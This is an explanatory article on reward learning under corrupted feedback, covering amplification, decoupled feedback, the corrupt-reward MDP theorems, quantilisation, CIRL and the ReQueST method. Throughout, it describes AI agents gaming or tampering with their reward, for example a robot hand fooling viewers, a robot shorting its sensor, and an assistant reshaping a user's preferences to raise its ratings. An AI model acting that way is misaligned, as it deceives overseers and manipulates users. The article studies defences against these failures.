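# Amplification and Decoupled Feedback on Hypotheticals in Reward Learning

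## What problems are amplification and decoupled feedback meant to solve?

Amplification and decoupled feedback are methods for reward learning, in which an AI system learns its objective from people's evaluations rather than from a formula a programmer wrote. Amplification gives the person judging the system's work several copies of the system as assistants, to improve the judgement. Decoupled feedback collects judgements about situations other than the one the system is in, or actions other than the one it has just taken, which makes it harder for the system's behaviour to distort how that behaviour is evaluated. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) set out the general idea of decoupling, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification.

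### Reward, and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, the system (usually called the "agent" in the literature) takes an action, the state changes, and the system receives a numerical reward. For a house-cleaning robot, the state might be the positions of the dirt, the furniture and the robot, and the actions might be motor commands. The system chooses actions according to its policy, a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of rewards over time, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, often with later rewards counting for less. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore be worth taking for what it leads to, and the training algorithm has to work out which earlier actions contributed to a later success.

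A reinforcement learning algorithm takes the reward as given. This causes little trouble in an Atari game, which has a built-in score. But Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most real tasks have no score, and the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the task done. For example, nobody has a formula for "clean", but a person can usually tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and much of their research programme depends on how far this assumption holds.

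Even a willing judge cannot rate every step, because a system may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. Developers therefore train a second model to stand in for the person. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the procedure into three steps:

1. People judge a sample of the system's outputs. With a chatbot they often see two conversations and mark the better one.
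2. A reward model r̂ learns to predict those judgements. Training adjusts it to make the sum of its errors, ∑ ℓ(r̂(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the i-th example, yᵢ is the judgement a person gave on it, and ℓ measures how far the model's scores disagree with that judgement. With comparisons, the error is small when the model scores the preferred conversation well above the other, and large when it confidently ranks them the wrong way round.
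3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original system to produce outputs that r̂ scores highly, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Developers repeat the cycle because a system that trains against a frozen reward model tends to find that model's errors. By 2023 this procedure had become the main way to fine-tune large language models before release.

A reward-learning system never has access to what its designers actually want. The true reward is the value they place on a state or action, and the observed reward is the number the system receives. That number comes from a person's opinion, passed through the equipment that records and transmits it and often through a reward model. Reward corruption is any mismatch between true and observed reward, whatever the cause. Everitt and colleagues stress that it is a harder problem than noise. Random errors average out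 with enough data, but a corrupt reward can err in the same direction every time, and a system that searches for high observed reward is likely to find states or actions where the error makes that reward too high.

### Two ways the signal goes wrong

Some tasks are too hard for the supervisor, meaning the person or process whose judgements supply the training signal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that compares two designs for a city's public transit network, with a human planner as supervisor. Developers could train the system to imitate the planner's verdicts, but those may be far from the best ones. They could instead train it on how real networks turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network present the same difficulty. One person cannot perform such tasks or take in enough of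 what the system observes to judge how well it is doing. Leike and colleagues add that, apart from delay, evaluation can be difficult because the work is too technical, such as machine code, or the object is too complex, such as a folded protein.

Training can also reward a system for exploiting what its supervisor cannot see. Developers who cannot measure long-term benefit to society will measure something else, perhaps the satisfaction users report. A system that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, using judgements from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of moving towards it, and the viewers could not tell the difference.

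The other failure can arise even on a task that anyone could judge. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. The true reward for standing in the shower is low, but a more competent supervisor would not help, because the supervisor's judgement never reaches the robot.

More experience does not correct the robot's mistake. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback is coupled, which means the system learns a state's reward only by being in that state and an action's reward only by taking that action. All the robot's evidence about the shower therefore comes from a sensor that is in the shower, and further visits produce the same false reading.

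When feedback comes from a person instead of a sensor, a system can corrupt it by changing the person. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to increase the satisfaction they report. Over time, it may learn to shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, or to get the user into the habit of giving high ratings. The system would still receive the ratings exactly as the user gave them.

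### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

A system can collect high observed reward for worthless behaviour in two ways, which call for different remedies. In reward gaming, as Leike and colleagues define it, the system exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The usual example of gaming comes from a boat-racing game, in which a system learned to score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, though every part of the scoring worked as programmed.

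Tampering is different because the system interferes with the process that determines its reward. A bug in *Super Mario World* lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so a capable enough system could in theory write itself a higher score. A system could also tamper with the feedback that trains a reward model, the observations that model uses, its code, or the machine register that holds the final reward.

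A better reward model would in principle solve gaming, though Leike and colleagues concede that achieving this in practice may be the greatest weakness of their approach. It would not prevent tampering, which bypasses or alters the reward model however accurate it is. The options for preventing tampering are to protect the hardware, software and feedback, or to arrange training so that the system gains nothing by interfering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore covers only tampering.

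The robot hand was gaming, because the images and the viewers' eyes worked as before and the hand exploited what the images could not show. Under the definition, the shower robot is tampering because its behaviour disables the sensor, whether or not it went there for that purpose. Cases that involve people are harder to classify. A chatbot that earns better ratings by sounding confident when it is wrong exploits a weakness its raters already had, which is closer to gaming. The assistant that reshapes its user's preferences changes the rater, which Uesato and colleagues count as tampering. In practice, there may be no sharp line between the two.

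### What each method does

Amplification addresses the first failure, in which the supervisor cannot tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano and colleagues let a human expert call on several copies of the system being trained. To compare the two transit designs, the expert asks the copies narrower questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Researchers call this splitting decomposition, and it can continue. The question of construction cost, for instance, divides into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The expert then combines the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts, such as how much weight to give distant costs against immediate ones. The system learns to reproduce the combined verdict, a step known as distillation, and the improved copies assist in the next round. This gives a training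 signal without a ten-year wait, provided that the expert and the copies together judge better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues reckon that the signal would still be useful if ten copies together did only 10 per cent better than one.

Decoupled feedback addresses the second failure, in which the system's own behaviour alters the signal. In the 2017 version by Everitt and colleagues, a system in one state receives reward information about another, randomly chosen state. The robot can thus receive a rating of standing in the shower while it is in the hallway and its sensor is dry. Because the short circuit depends on where the robot is and not on which state is being rated, ratings received elsewhere can contradict the false one. The theorems address how many ratings are needed and how much corruption the scheme can tolerate. Some older ideas also involve learning about states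 other than the system's own. A system that learns values from stories gets information about events far from its own situation, and a system that watches an expert learns about the states the expert steers towards.

Uesato and colleagues use a weaker form of decoupling. Their supervisor is asked about an action in the system's current state, but that action is drawn independently of the one the system takes. If the action taken inflates the feedback, the inflated rating goes to the queried action. As long as the inflation is the same for every query, tampering gains no advantage over other actions.

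Much of this feedback concerns hypotheticals. A hypothetical is a situation or action that someone describes or simulates for the supervisor to judge, without anyone having carried it out. The supervisor and the feedback are real. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues remark that many methods for learning a reward function rely on amplification, on "feedback on hypotheticals, sometimes called decoupled feedback", or on both. Decoupled feedback can also concern real events, however, since a robot in the hallway might get a rating of a room it cleaned yesterday. Hypotheticals also let a supervisor rule something out before it happens. A cooking robot should learn that poisonous ingredients are unacceptable without first serving them, and Leike and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could teach such things through simulated scenes or, more practically, through descriptions in ordinary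 language.

Both methods descend from the approval-directed agent, which Paul Christiano, later the first author of the amplification paper, proposed in 2014. As he restated the rule in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent should take the action that the human operator would rate most highly on reflection. The operator's rating has to account for the action's expected later consequences. Foreseeing these is hard work, and amplification is a way to share it. The rule also applies to actions still under consideration, so an operator can rate one that the system never takes. Uesato and colleagues based their form of decoupling on this.

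### Why neither method replaces the other

Even if decoupling were perfect, so that the system could not influence the transit planner's ratings or alter them afterward, her ratings would still be guesses about how a network will be running in ten years' time, and the system would learn her errors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume accurate approval and leave how to obtain it to later work.

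Suppose the house robot has the best supervisor imaginable, with as many assistants as needed. The supervisor correctly concludes that standing in the shower is worth nothing. But when the robot steps into the shower, the sensor shorts and the robot observes the maximum reward. The robot learns from that observed reward, so the supervisor's careful judgement has no effect on what it learns.

Each method can also increase the need for the other. Decoupling can make judging harder, because a supervisor who rates an action that nobody carried out must imagine what would have followed. Uesato and colleagues name amplification as one thing that might help. But amplification puts copies of the system among the supervisor's advisers, which creates another way the system could influence its own feedback.

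## When can an agent learn the true reward from corrupted feedback?

An agent that receives some false rewards can still learn the true ones if it can check each reward from several places and its designers know a limit on how many of those places give false readings. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017, and also proved that no agent can do well without some such limit. Their proofs use a model they call the corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP).

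### A model of corrupt reward

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward for each state, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A CRMDP splits the reward in two. The true reward function Ṙ gives each state its true reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the corruption function C turns that number into the observed reward:

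R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

A dot marks the true reward, and a hat marks the observed reward. When the house robot is in the hallway, C returns the true reward unchanged, so the observed reward is correct. In the shower, where the sensor short-circuits, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent observes its state and the value of R̂ there, but never Ṙ or C.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the true reward an agent misses by not knowing which world it is in. If G_t(μ, π) is the true reward that policy π can expect to collect over t steps in world μ, then

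Reg(μ, π, t) = max_π′ G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π)

Dividing the regret by t gives a number between 0, for an agent that does as well as a fully informed one, and 1. The agent knows only that its world belongs to some class of possible worlds, and the theorems concern its regret in the worst world of that class. This is a demanding standard, since an agent can do well in almost every world and still fail because of one.

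### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then each world has a counterpart with reversed true rewards that looks exactly the same to the agent. This counterpart is constructed by replacing every true reward r with 1 − r and the corruption function C_s with C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), which undoes the reversal before applying C_s.

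For example, in one world baking cakes is worth 0.9 to the robot's owners and showering is worth 0, but the sensor reads 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In a second world, baking cakes is worth 0.1 and showering is worth 1. The sensor gives the same two readings there, but it is accurate in the shower and faulty in the kitchen.

Because the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. A step that earns r in one world earns 1 − r in the other, so the agent's totals in the two worlds over t steps add up to t. Let M be the most any policy could earn in the first world, m the least, and G what this agent earns there. Its regret in the first world is M − G. In the second world, the best policy earns t − m and the agent earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

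Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, applying the argument to the world where that gap is widest gives the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues interpret this to mean that no agent can outperform a random one. The inequality is slightly weaker than that, but it still rules out an agent that reliably does well.

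*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the mirror argument into a small game. A player has two buttons, one of which earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result, and the reports would be the same under both explanations however long the game goes on.

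### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the reward it observes. One response to corrupted feedback is to design an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and tries to maximise the true reward instead. It would assign a probability to each possible world, update those probabilities as rewards came in, and choose the policy with the highest expected true reward. It would not seek high readings for their own sake, so it would stay out of the shower if it came to believe that the shower reading was false.

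Everitt and colleagues tested this agent under generous assumptions. The first limits corruption. Some states, S^safe, are certain to give correct readings, for instance because the agent is back in the laboratory where its designers built it. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Assuming instead that every reading is nearly right would exclude the cases of interest, because the error in the shower is as large as an error can be. The second assumption makes the environment easy. The agent can travel from any state to any other and stay in any state. Good states are also common, in that for every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have true reward below δ. At least half of the risky states therefore have true reward of ½ or more.

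Even so, the careful agent can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6, and so on up to 1, and at most two states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it considers best, probably the one with an observed reward of 1. But it would observe the same rewards if that state's true reward were 1/6 and the true reward of the state observed at 1/6 were 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and high rewards are as common as the assumption requires. The agent then loses 5/6 of a point at every step. In general, the regret per step is 1 − 1/|S^risky|, which approaches the maximum as the number of risky states grows.

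Making the agent more suspicious of high readings does not help, because an agent that distrusted them enough to prefer the state with a reading of 1/6 would suffer the same loss in the world where every reading is correct. The result holds for almost any prior beliefs the designers might give the agent, except some that are so even-handed that no state ever stands out. But it covers only the worst world, and an agent whose prior happened to suit its actual world would do better.

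Under coupled feedback, every state is "self-observing", as Everitt and colleagues put it, so no reading taken in another state can contradict a false one. Even a careful agent that reasons correctly from its evidence cannot distinguish a good state from one with a broken sensor.

### Decoupled feedback, formally

Decoupled feedback makes such cross-checks possible. In the formal model, a separate observed reward function R̂_s for each state s replaces the single function R̂. When the agent is in state s, it receives a pair

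⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩

where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂_s(s′) is the reward that the agent observes for s′ from s. Some states may not be observable from s, in which case the agent sees a blank, written #. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which everything except the agent's own state is blank.

The limit on corruption still applies, but a state now counts as corrupt if the agent receives any false reading while in it, whichever state the reading is about. Safe states give only correct readings or blanks, and at most q of the risky states are corrupt. In the robot example, the shower is corrupt and the hallway is not.

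Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states whose rewards are either 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Under ordinary feedback, it reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Under decoupled feedback, it can read both rewards in each state, and in each it gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible true reward function to fit the readings.

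| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | state 2 | both |
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 1, 0 | both | both |
| 1, 1 | state 1 | both |

If at most one state is corrupt, ordinary feedback leaves three of the four candidate rewards possible. Decoupled feedback leaves only one, because any other would require both states to give the same false reading. The ambiguity under ordinary feedback is now called partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as several rewards being equally plausible given the feedback.

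### When cross-checking works

The main positive theorem extends this example to any finite number of states. If the agent can observe each state's reward from either at least one safe state or more than 2q states, then some policy learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time.

The proof uses a majority vote. A reading from a safe observer is correct by assumption. If s′ has no safe observer, it has at least 2q + 1 observers, of which at most q are corrupt. At least q + 1 observers therefore report the same true reward, and they outvote the corrupt ones even if those all report the same false value. The agent only needs to visit every observer often enough to collect its reading of every state, which a random walk will eventually do.

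The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example q is 1, so the theorem requires three observers of each state. There are only two, but the agent still succeeds because they agree. In general, any value that q + 1 observers report must be right, since they cannot all be corrupt. The larger number required by the theorem guarantees an answer whatever the observers report. If the two observers in the example had disagreed, the agent could not have told which was right. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also succeed with somewhat fewer observers by working out which states are corrupt and excluding them. Once the agent catches an observer giving one false reading, it can ignore that observer's other readings, which leaves one fewer corrupt observer among the rest.

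A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the regret per step of the previous section's careful agent tends to zero when feedback is decoupled. The agent reasons exactly as it did under coupled feedback, where it could lose almost everything. The proof first constructs a simpler policy that explores at random until it has learned the true rewards and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm whose total regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of time. The careful agent chooses its policy to minimise expected regret over all the worlds it considers possible. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in any of those worlds, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the simpler policy, so its chosen policy would not be the one that minimises expected regret.

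### How much the theorems promise

"Finite" can still mean a very long time. The proof bounds the expected number of steps by

4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where D is the diameter of the environment, the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. For a tiny world with ten states, four actions and a diameter of 5, this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. The exponential term reflects the chance that a random walk stumbles on the right sequence of actions. It is only an upper bound, and a poor guide to what a sensible agent would need. An agent that already knew its way around the same world, and toured the ten states in turn, would collect all hundred readings in a few thousand steps. But the argument does require the agent to visit every state, including any that are dangerous, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when there are infinitely many states and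 the agent has to generalise from those it has seen.

The agent must also know q or an upper bound on it, which the feedback does not provide. Everitt and colleagues point out that the mirror argument has a counterpart for decoupled feedback, because an agent with no limit on corruption cannot distinguish a world where every reading is true from one where every reading is consistently false. If the designers assume at most two corrupt places and there are five, the vote can give the wrong answer with no sign of error.

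The most restrictive assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what is being judged. This fits a sensor that malfunctions when wet, but not a supervisor who wrongly believes that a house that smells of bleach is clean. She will give the same mistaken rating whether the robot asks from the hallway, the kitchen or the laboratory, so all three count as corrupt by the definition, and a majority vote among them returns her mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and misjudgement by the supervisor probably call for different assumptions.

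*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) counts errors differently. An adversary sees each correct label and may flip it, up to C times in total over K episodes. The learner gets one label per episode and cannot ask again, so it cannot cross-check in the 2017 sense. This model handles occasional sabotage of any label, but it offers little protection against the supervisor with the bleach, who uses up another flip every time the question arises.

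The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. An agent that can interfere with the channel carrying all its later ratings could make every state corrupt at once. Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval relies on a different assumption about how an action affects feedback and does not use the vote.

Even where the true reward is learnable, an agent may have an incentive to corrupt its own data. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, consider an agent that maximises the output of a reward model that keeps learning. Decoupled data can teach the model to give low reward for interference, but a far-sighted agent might accept the low reward for a while and keep supplying false data until the model no longer gave interference a low reward. They conclude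 that decoupled data is valuable but may not suffice by itself, and they leave open how rich it would have to be.

An agent may also make poor use of the evidence it gets. Nik Khah tested this by giving language models the button game along with one "verified record", an independent statement of the true reward from a single round and the reward the scorekeeper had reported. A scorekeeper who starts lying in this game never stops, so one record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is honest. The models had to answer that question with a single letter.

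The models were much better at detecting lies than at recognising honesty. When the scorekeeper was lying, Qwen2.5-72B was right every time and Llama-3.1-70B more than 99 per cent of the time. When the scorekeeper was honest and nothing in the game had changed, the Qwen model called it a liar in 38 per cent of cases and the Llama model in 26 per cent. The error rate also varied with irrelevant details, such as which round the record covered or which letter stood for "honest". The Qwen model answered perfectly in the unchanged game when the prompt stated the answer outright, so reading comprehension was not the obstacle for it.

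The experiment is limited because its models date from 2024 and had no room to reason before answering. Nik Khah also notes that a strict reading of the preregistered rules discounts the Llama figure. Even so, the experiment distinguishes lowering trust in the channel after a failed check from raising it after a passed one, which the theorems treat together. The second theorem assumes an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly and so does both equally reliably, but these models managed only the first. They also didn't consistently act on a correct diagnosis. Even when the Qwen models had identified a lying scorekeeper, they still believed what it said about a new pair of buttons more than 80 per cent of the time when asked separately which one gave the reward.

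### Which ways of learning meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues applied their condition to four ways of learning a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails it unless every state is safe or there is no corruption, because each state has only itself as an observer, and one observer is more than 2q only when q is 0.

Learning values from stories does much better, because news reports, novels and fairy tales can describe any situation and an agent can hear them in many different places. Each state can therefore realistically have more than 2q observers. A sensory fault might make every story heard in one place praise the agent, but stories heard elsewhere would contradict those. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of some situation, can meet the other half of the condition, because the supervisor can evaluate any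 state while the agent is safe in the laboratory. Both conclusions cover only sensory faults, not a biased selection of stories or a supervisor who misjudges situations that have never occurred.

The fourth method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a borderline case. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where a^H and a^R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and has to learn more from what the human does.

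Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function by assuming that the person acts optimally alone. In the cooperative version, CIRL, the human can gain by acting less efficiently if this teaches the robot more. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two items in total, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

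Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, she would make two. If a robot starts with no view either way and treats her choice as expert behaviour, it learns only that θ is above ½ and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 in value, but a robot that interprets her choice as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Finding the best pair of strategies is hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see θ, in which the robot's current beliefs about θ are all it needs to remember from the past. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then exponentially reduced the computation required and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. According to *Corrigible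 Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over the robot's beliefs still takes too much computation to do while the robot is operating.

In 2017, safety researchers informally disputed whether a CIRL agent is vulnerable to corrupt reward. Some argued that such an agent has no motive to corrupt its observations because it uses them only as evidence about what the human wants. The six-state example shows why this is not a sufficient defence. Others argued that a CIRL agent is as exposed as any other agent because it observes only the human's action, which is a consequence of the reward function.

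When the human chooses one action over another, the robot learns that the chosen action leads to states at least as good as those the other leads to. This is decoupled feedback, because it concerns states other than the present one, but it covers only states a few steps away. A given state may therefore be observed from too few states for the accurate feedback to outvote the corrupt feedback.

Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which this happens. There are two states, and the robot can go to either at any time. It can also wait, and in state 2 waiting lets the human's action influence where they go next. Each time the robot waits there, it sees the human choose the action that favours staying in state 2, but half the time they end up in state 1 anyway.

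Two explanations predict exactly the same observations. The human may like state 2 and have only an even chance of remaining in it. Or the human may like state 1 and be trying to get there, with an even chance of success, while a fault in state 2 makes the robot misperceive the action. A robot that considers faults less likely than working sensors will adopt the first explanation and stay in state 2 permanently. If the second explanation is true, the robot's regret is as high as possible. Observations from state 1 could have exposed the fault, but the human's actions have no effect there and so provide no information.

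Everitt and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary agents, because the example requires an elaborate arrangement of probabilities, while a single broken sensor can mislead an ordinary agent. The original version of CIRL assumes that the human and the robot both see the full state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops that assumption to study whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever do best by interfering with what the human can observe.

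Everitt and colleagues think the safest course is to combine several sources of evidence. People learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements of particular situations, and a fault in one of these need not affect the others. The showering robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, or notice that nobody in the house ever puts a robot in the shower.

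### Quantilisation, when richer data is not available

Rich feedback is hard to obtain, and sometimes an agent has only its own reward signal to learn from. For this case, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. An agent that always took the most extreme apple might pick the rotten one every time.

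A higher threshold δ gives the agent better states to pick from but fewer of them, so it is more likely to pick a corrupt one. Under the limited-corruption and easy-environment assumptions, the best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². If two states in 2,000 are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 63 states pass it. The agent then has roughly a 97 per cent chance of picking an uncorrupted state with a reward of at least 0.97, so its regret is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the two agents that pick a single best state can have regret close to 1.

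The agent has to randomise over states. Common exploration methods choose actions at random, which doesn't protect the agent if a hundred actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good one. The guarantee also weakens considerably when the agent has to keep moving to collect reward. In that setting, the general quantilising agent must evaluate every fixed policy, which the paper describes as impractical.

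Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less, although its observed reward was above 0.9. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77 depending on the threshold, close to the 0.72 that a random choice among the five high-scoring tiles should give.

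The results are harder to interpret with a single goal tile. The same two tiles qualify at all three thresholds tested (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), so the average should be about 0.45 each time. The actual averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and the agent they ran may have differed from the one in the theorem. Results also varied greatly from run to run, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

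A related problem arises when developers draw N answers from a language model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. As N grows, the reward model is increasingly likely to have overrated the chosen answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant that penalises answers the language model would rarely give, and proves that the variant's performance does not decline as N increases. The proof assumes that the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers in the same order as the true reward.

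Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that limiting optimisation in general is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is sound.

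## How can people judge behaviour that has not happened?

The majority vote in the previous section requires people to rate states that the agent is not in, including some that its owners may never want it to enter. Developers can describe an action in words before the agent takes it, or show the supervisor a simulation of what the agent might do. They can also have a system answer questions and score a random selection of the answers without letting anyone read them, so that those answers cannot influence the events they predict.

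Describing the action is the simplest of these. Uesato and colleagues imagine an agent that sends its supervisor a written proposal and waits for a score before acting. An action that would corrupt the feedback cannot inflate its own score, because the supervisor scores it before the agent takes it. But the agent has to wait for a person at every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical, and the person has to predict the action's consequences. In a simulation, a model predicts the consequences and the person only has to evaluate them.

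### How ReQueST chooses what to ask

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The method has five steps:

1. An agent explores the training environment, and developers use its records to train two models. A generative model learns what starting states look like, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Together they give p(τ), the likelihood of a trajectory.
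2. A search program constructs an imaginary trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). The acquisition function J estimates how useful it would be to have the trajectory labelled. The other term penalises unrealistic trajectories, and λ sets how heavily.
3. The user labels each transition in the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The developers retrain the reward model, a group of neural networks that estimate the probability of each label. The predicted reward is the average of three fixed values, weighted by those probabilities. In a driving game, Reddy and colleagues used 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral.
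5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward model, and only then do the developers deploy an agent. The agent uses the dynamics model to plan the actions with the highest predicted reward, and keeps replanning as it goes.

Ideally, J would measure how much a label would improve the final agent. That would take too much computation, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and generate one trajectory from each in every round.

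| What the search maximises | What the query is for |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | Getting labels that are likely to change the reward model |
| Predicted reward | Finding behaviour that the reward model overrates, before an agent exploits it |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Collecting examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Covering a wide range of behaviour, especially early on, when disagreement is a poor guide to uncertainty |

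In a navigation task, for example, the agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. The reward model started from a few demonstrations that ran from the bottom left corner up and right to the goal. It extrapolated high reward further in the same direction, so the first high-reward queries appeared in the top right corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it. Later queries clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap, where the networks' predictions differed most.

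### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users instead of people to provide labels in these experiments. The simulated users already had the correct labels, so the results show what ReQueST can do when the supervisor's judgement is perfect.

They tested it on handwritten digits, the navigation task and a car-racing video game. In the navigation task, each query was a single transition and each round required four labels. In the racing game, each query was a sequence of 50 transitions and each round required 200 labels. For comparison, they trained other reward models on labels of real behaviour in the training environment. That behaviour came from either an agent that maximised the current reward model or one that acted at random.

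ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of these baselines. In the navigation task, its reward model detected every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baseline reward models detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

The navigation task strongly favoured ReQueST, which makes the result less impressive. In training, the agent started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely came near it, while in the test it started on the trap's side of the map. The baselines could get labels only for places the agent had reached, whereas ReQueST could get them for any point on the map, because Reddy and colleagues had programmed the dynamics by hand and set λ to zero. When they tested under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, on both the navigation task and the digits.

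The racing game is better evidence because training and test conditions were the same and ReQueST still performed best. Removing the queries that minimised predicted reward hurt performance most in that game, because unsafe states were rare unless the search targeted them.

The claim to safety is weak in step 1, where the agent explored by acting at random. In a real environment, this could mean driving off the road. Reddy and colleagues reply that developers can reuse one dynamics model for many tasks, so they don't have to repeat the exploration for each one, and that safe demonstrations by people could replace random exploration.

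### Human judgements in a 3D environment

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried both safe demonstrations and human labels. Their agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, an ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so such an agent could tamper with its reward by pushing them.

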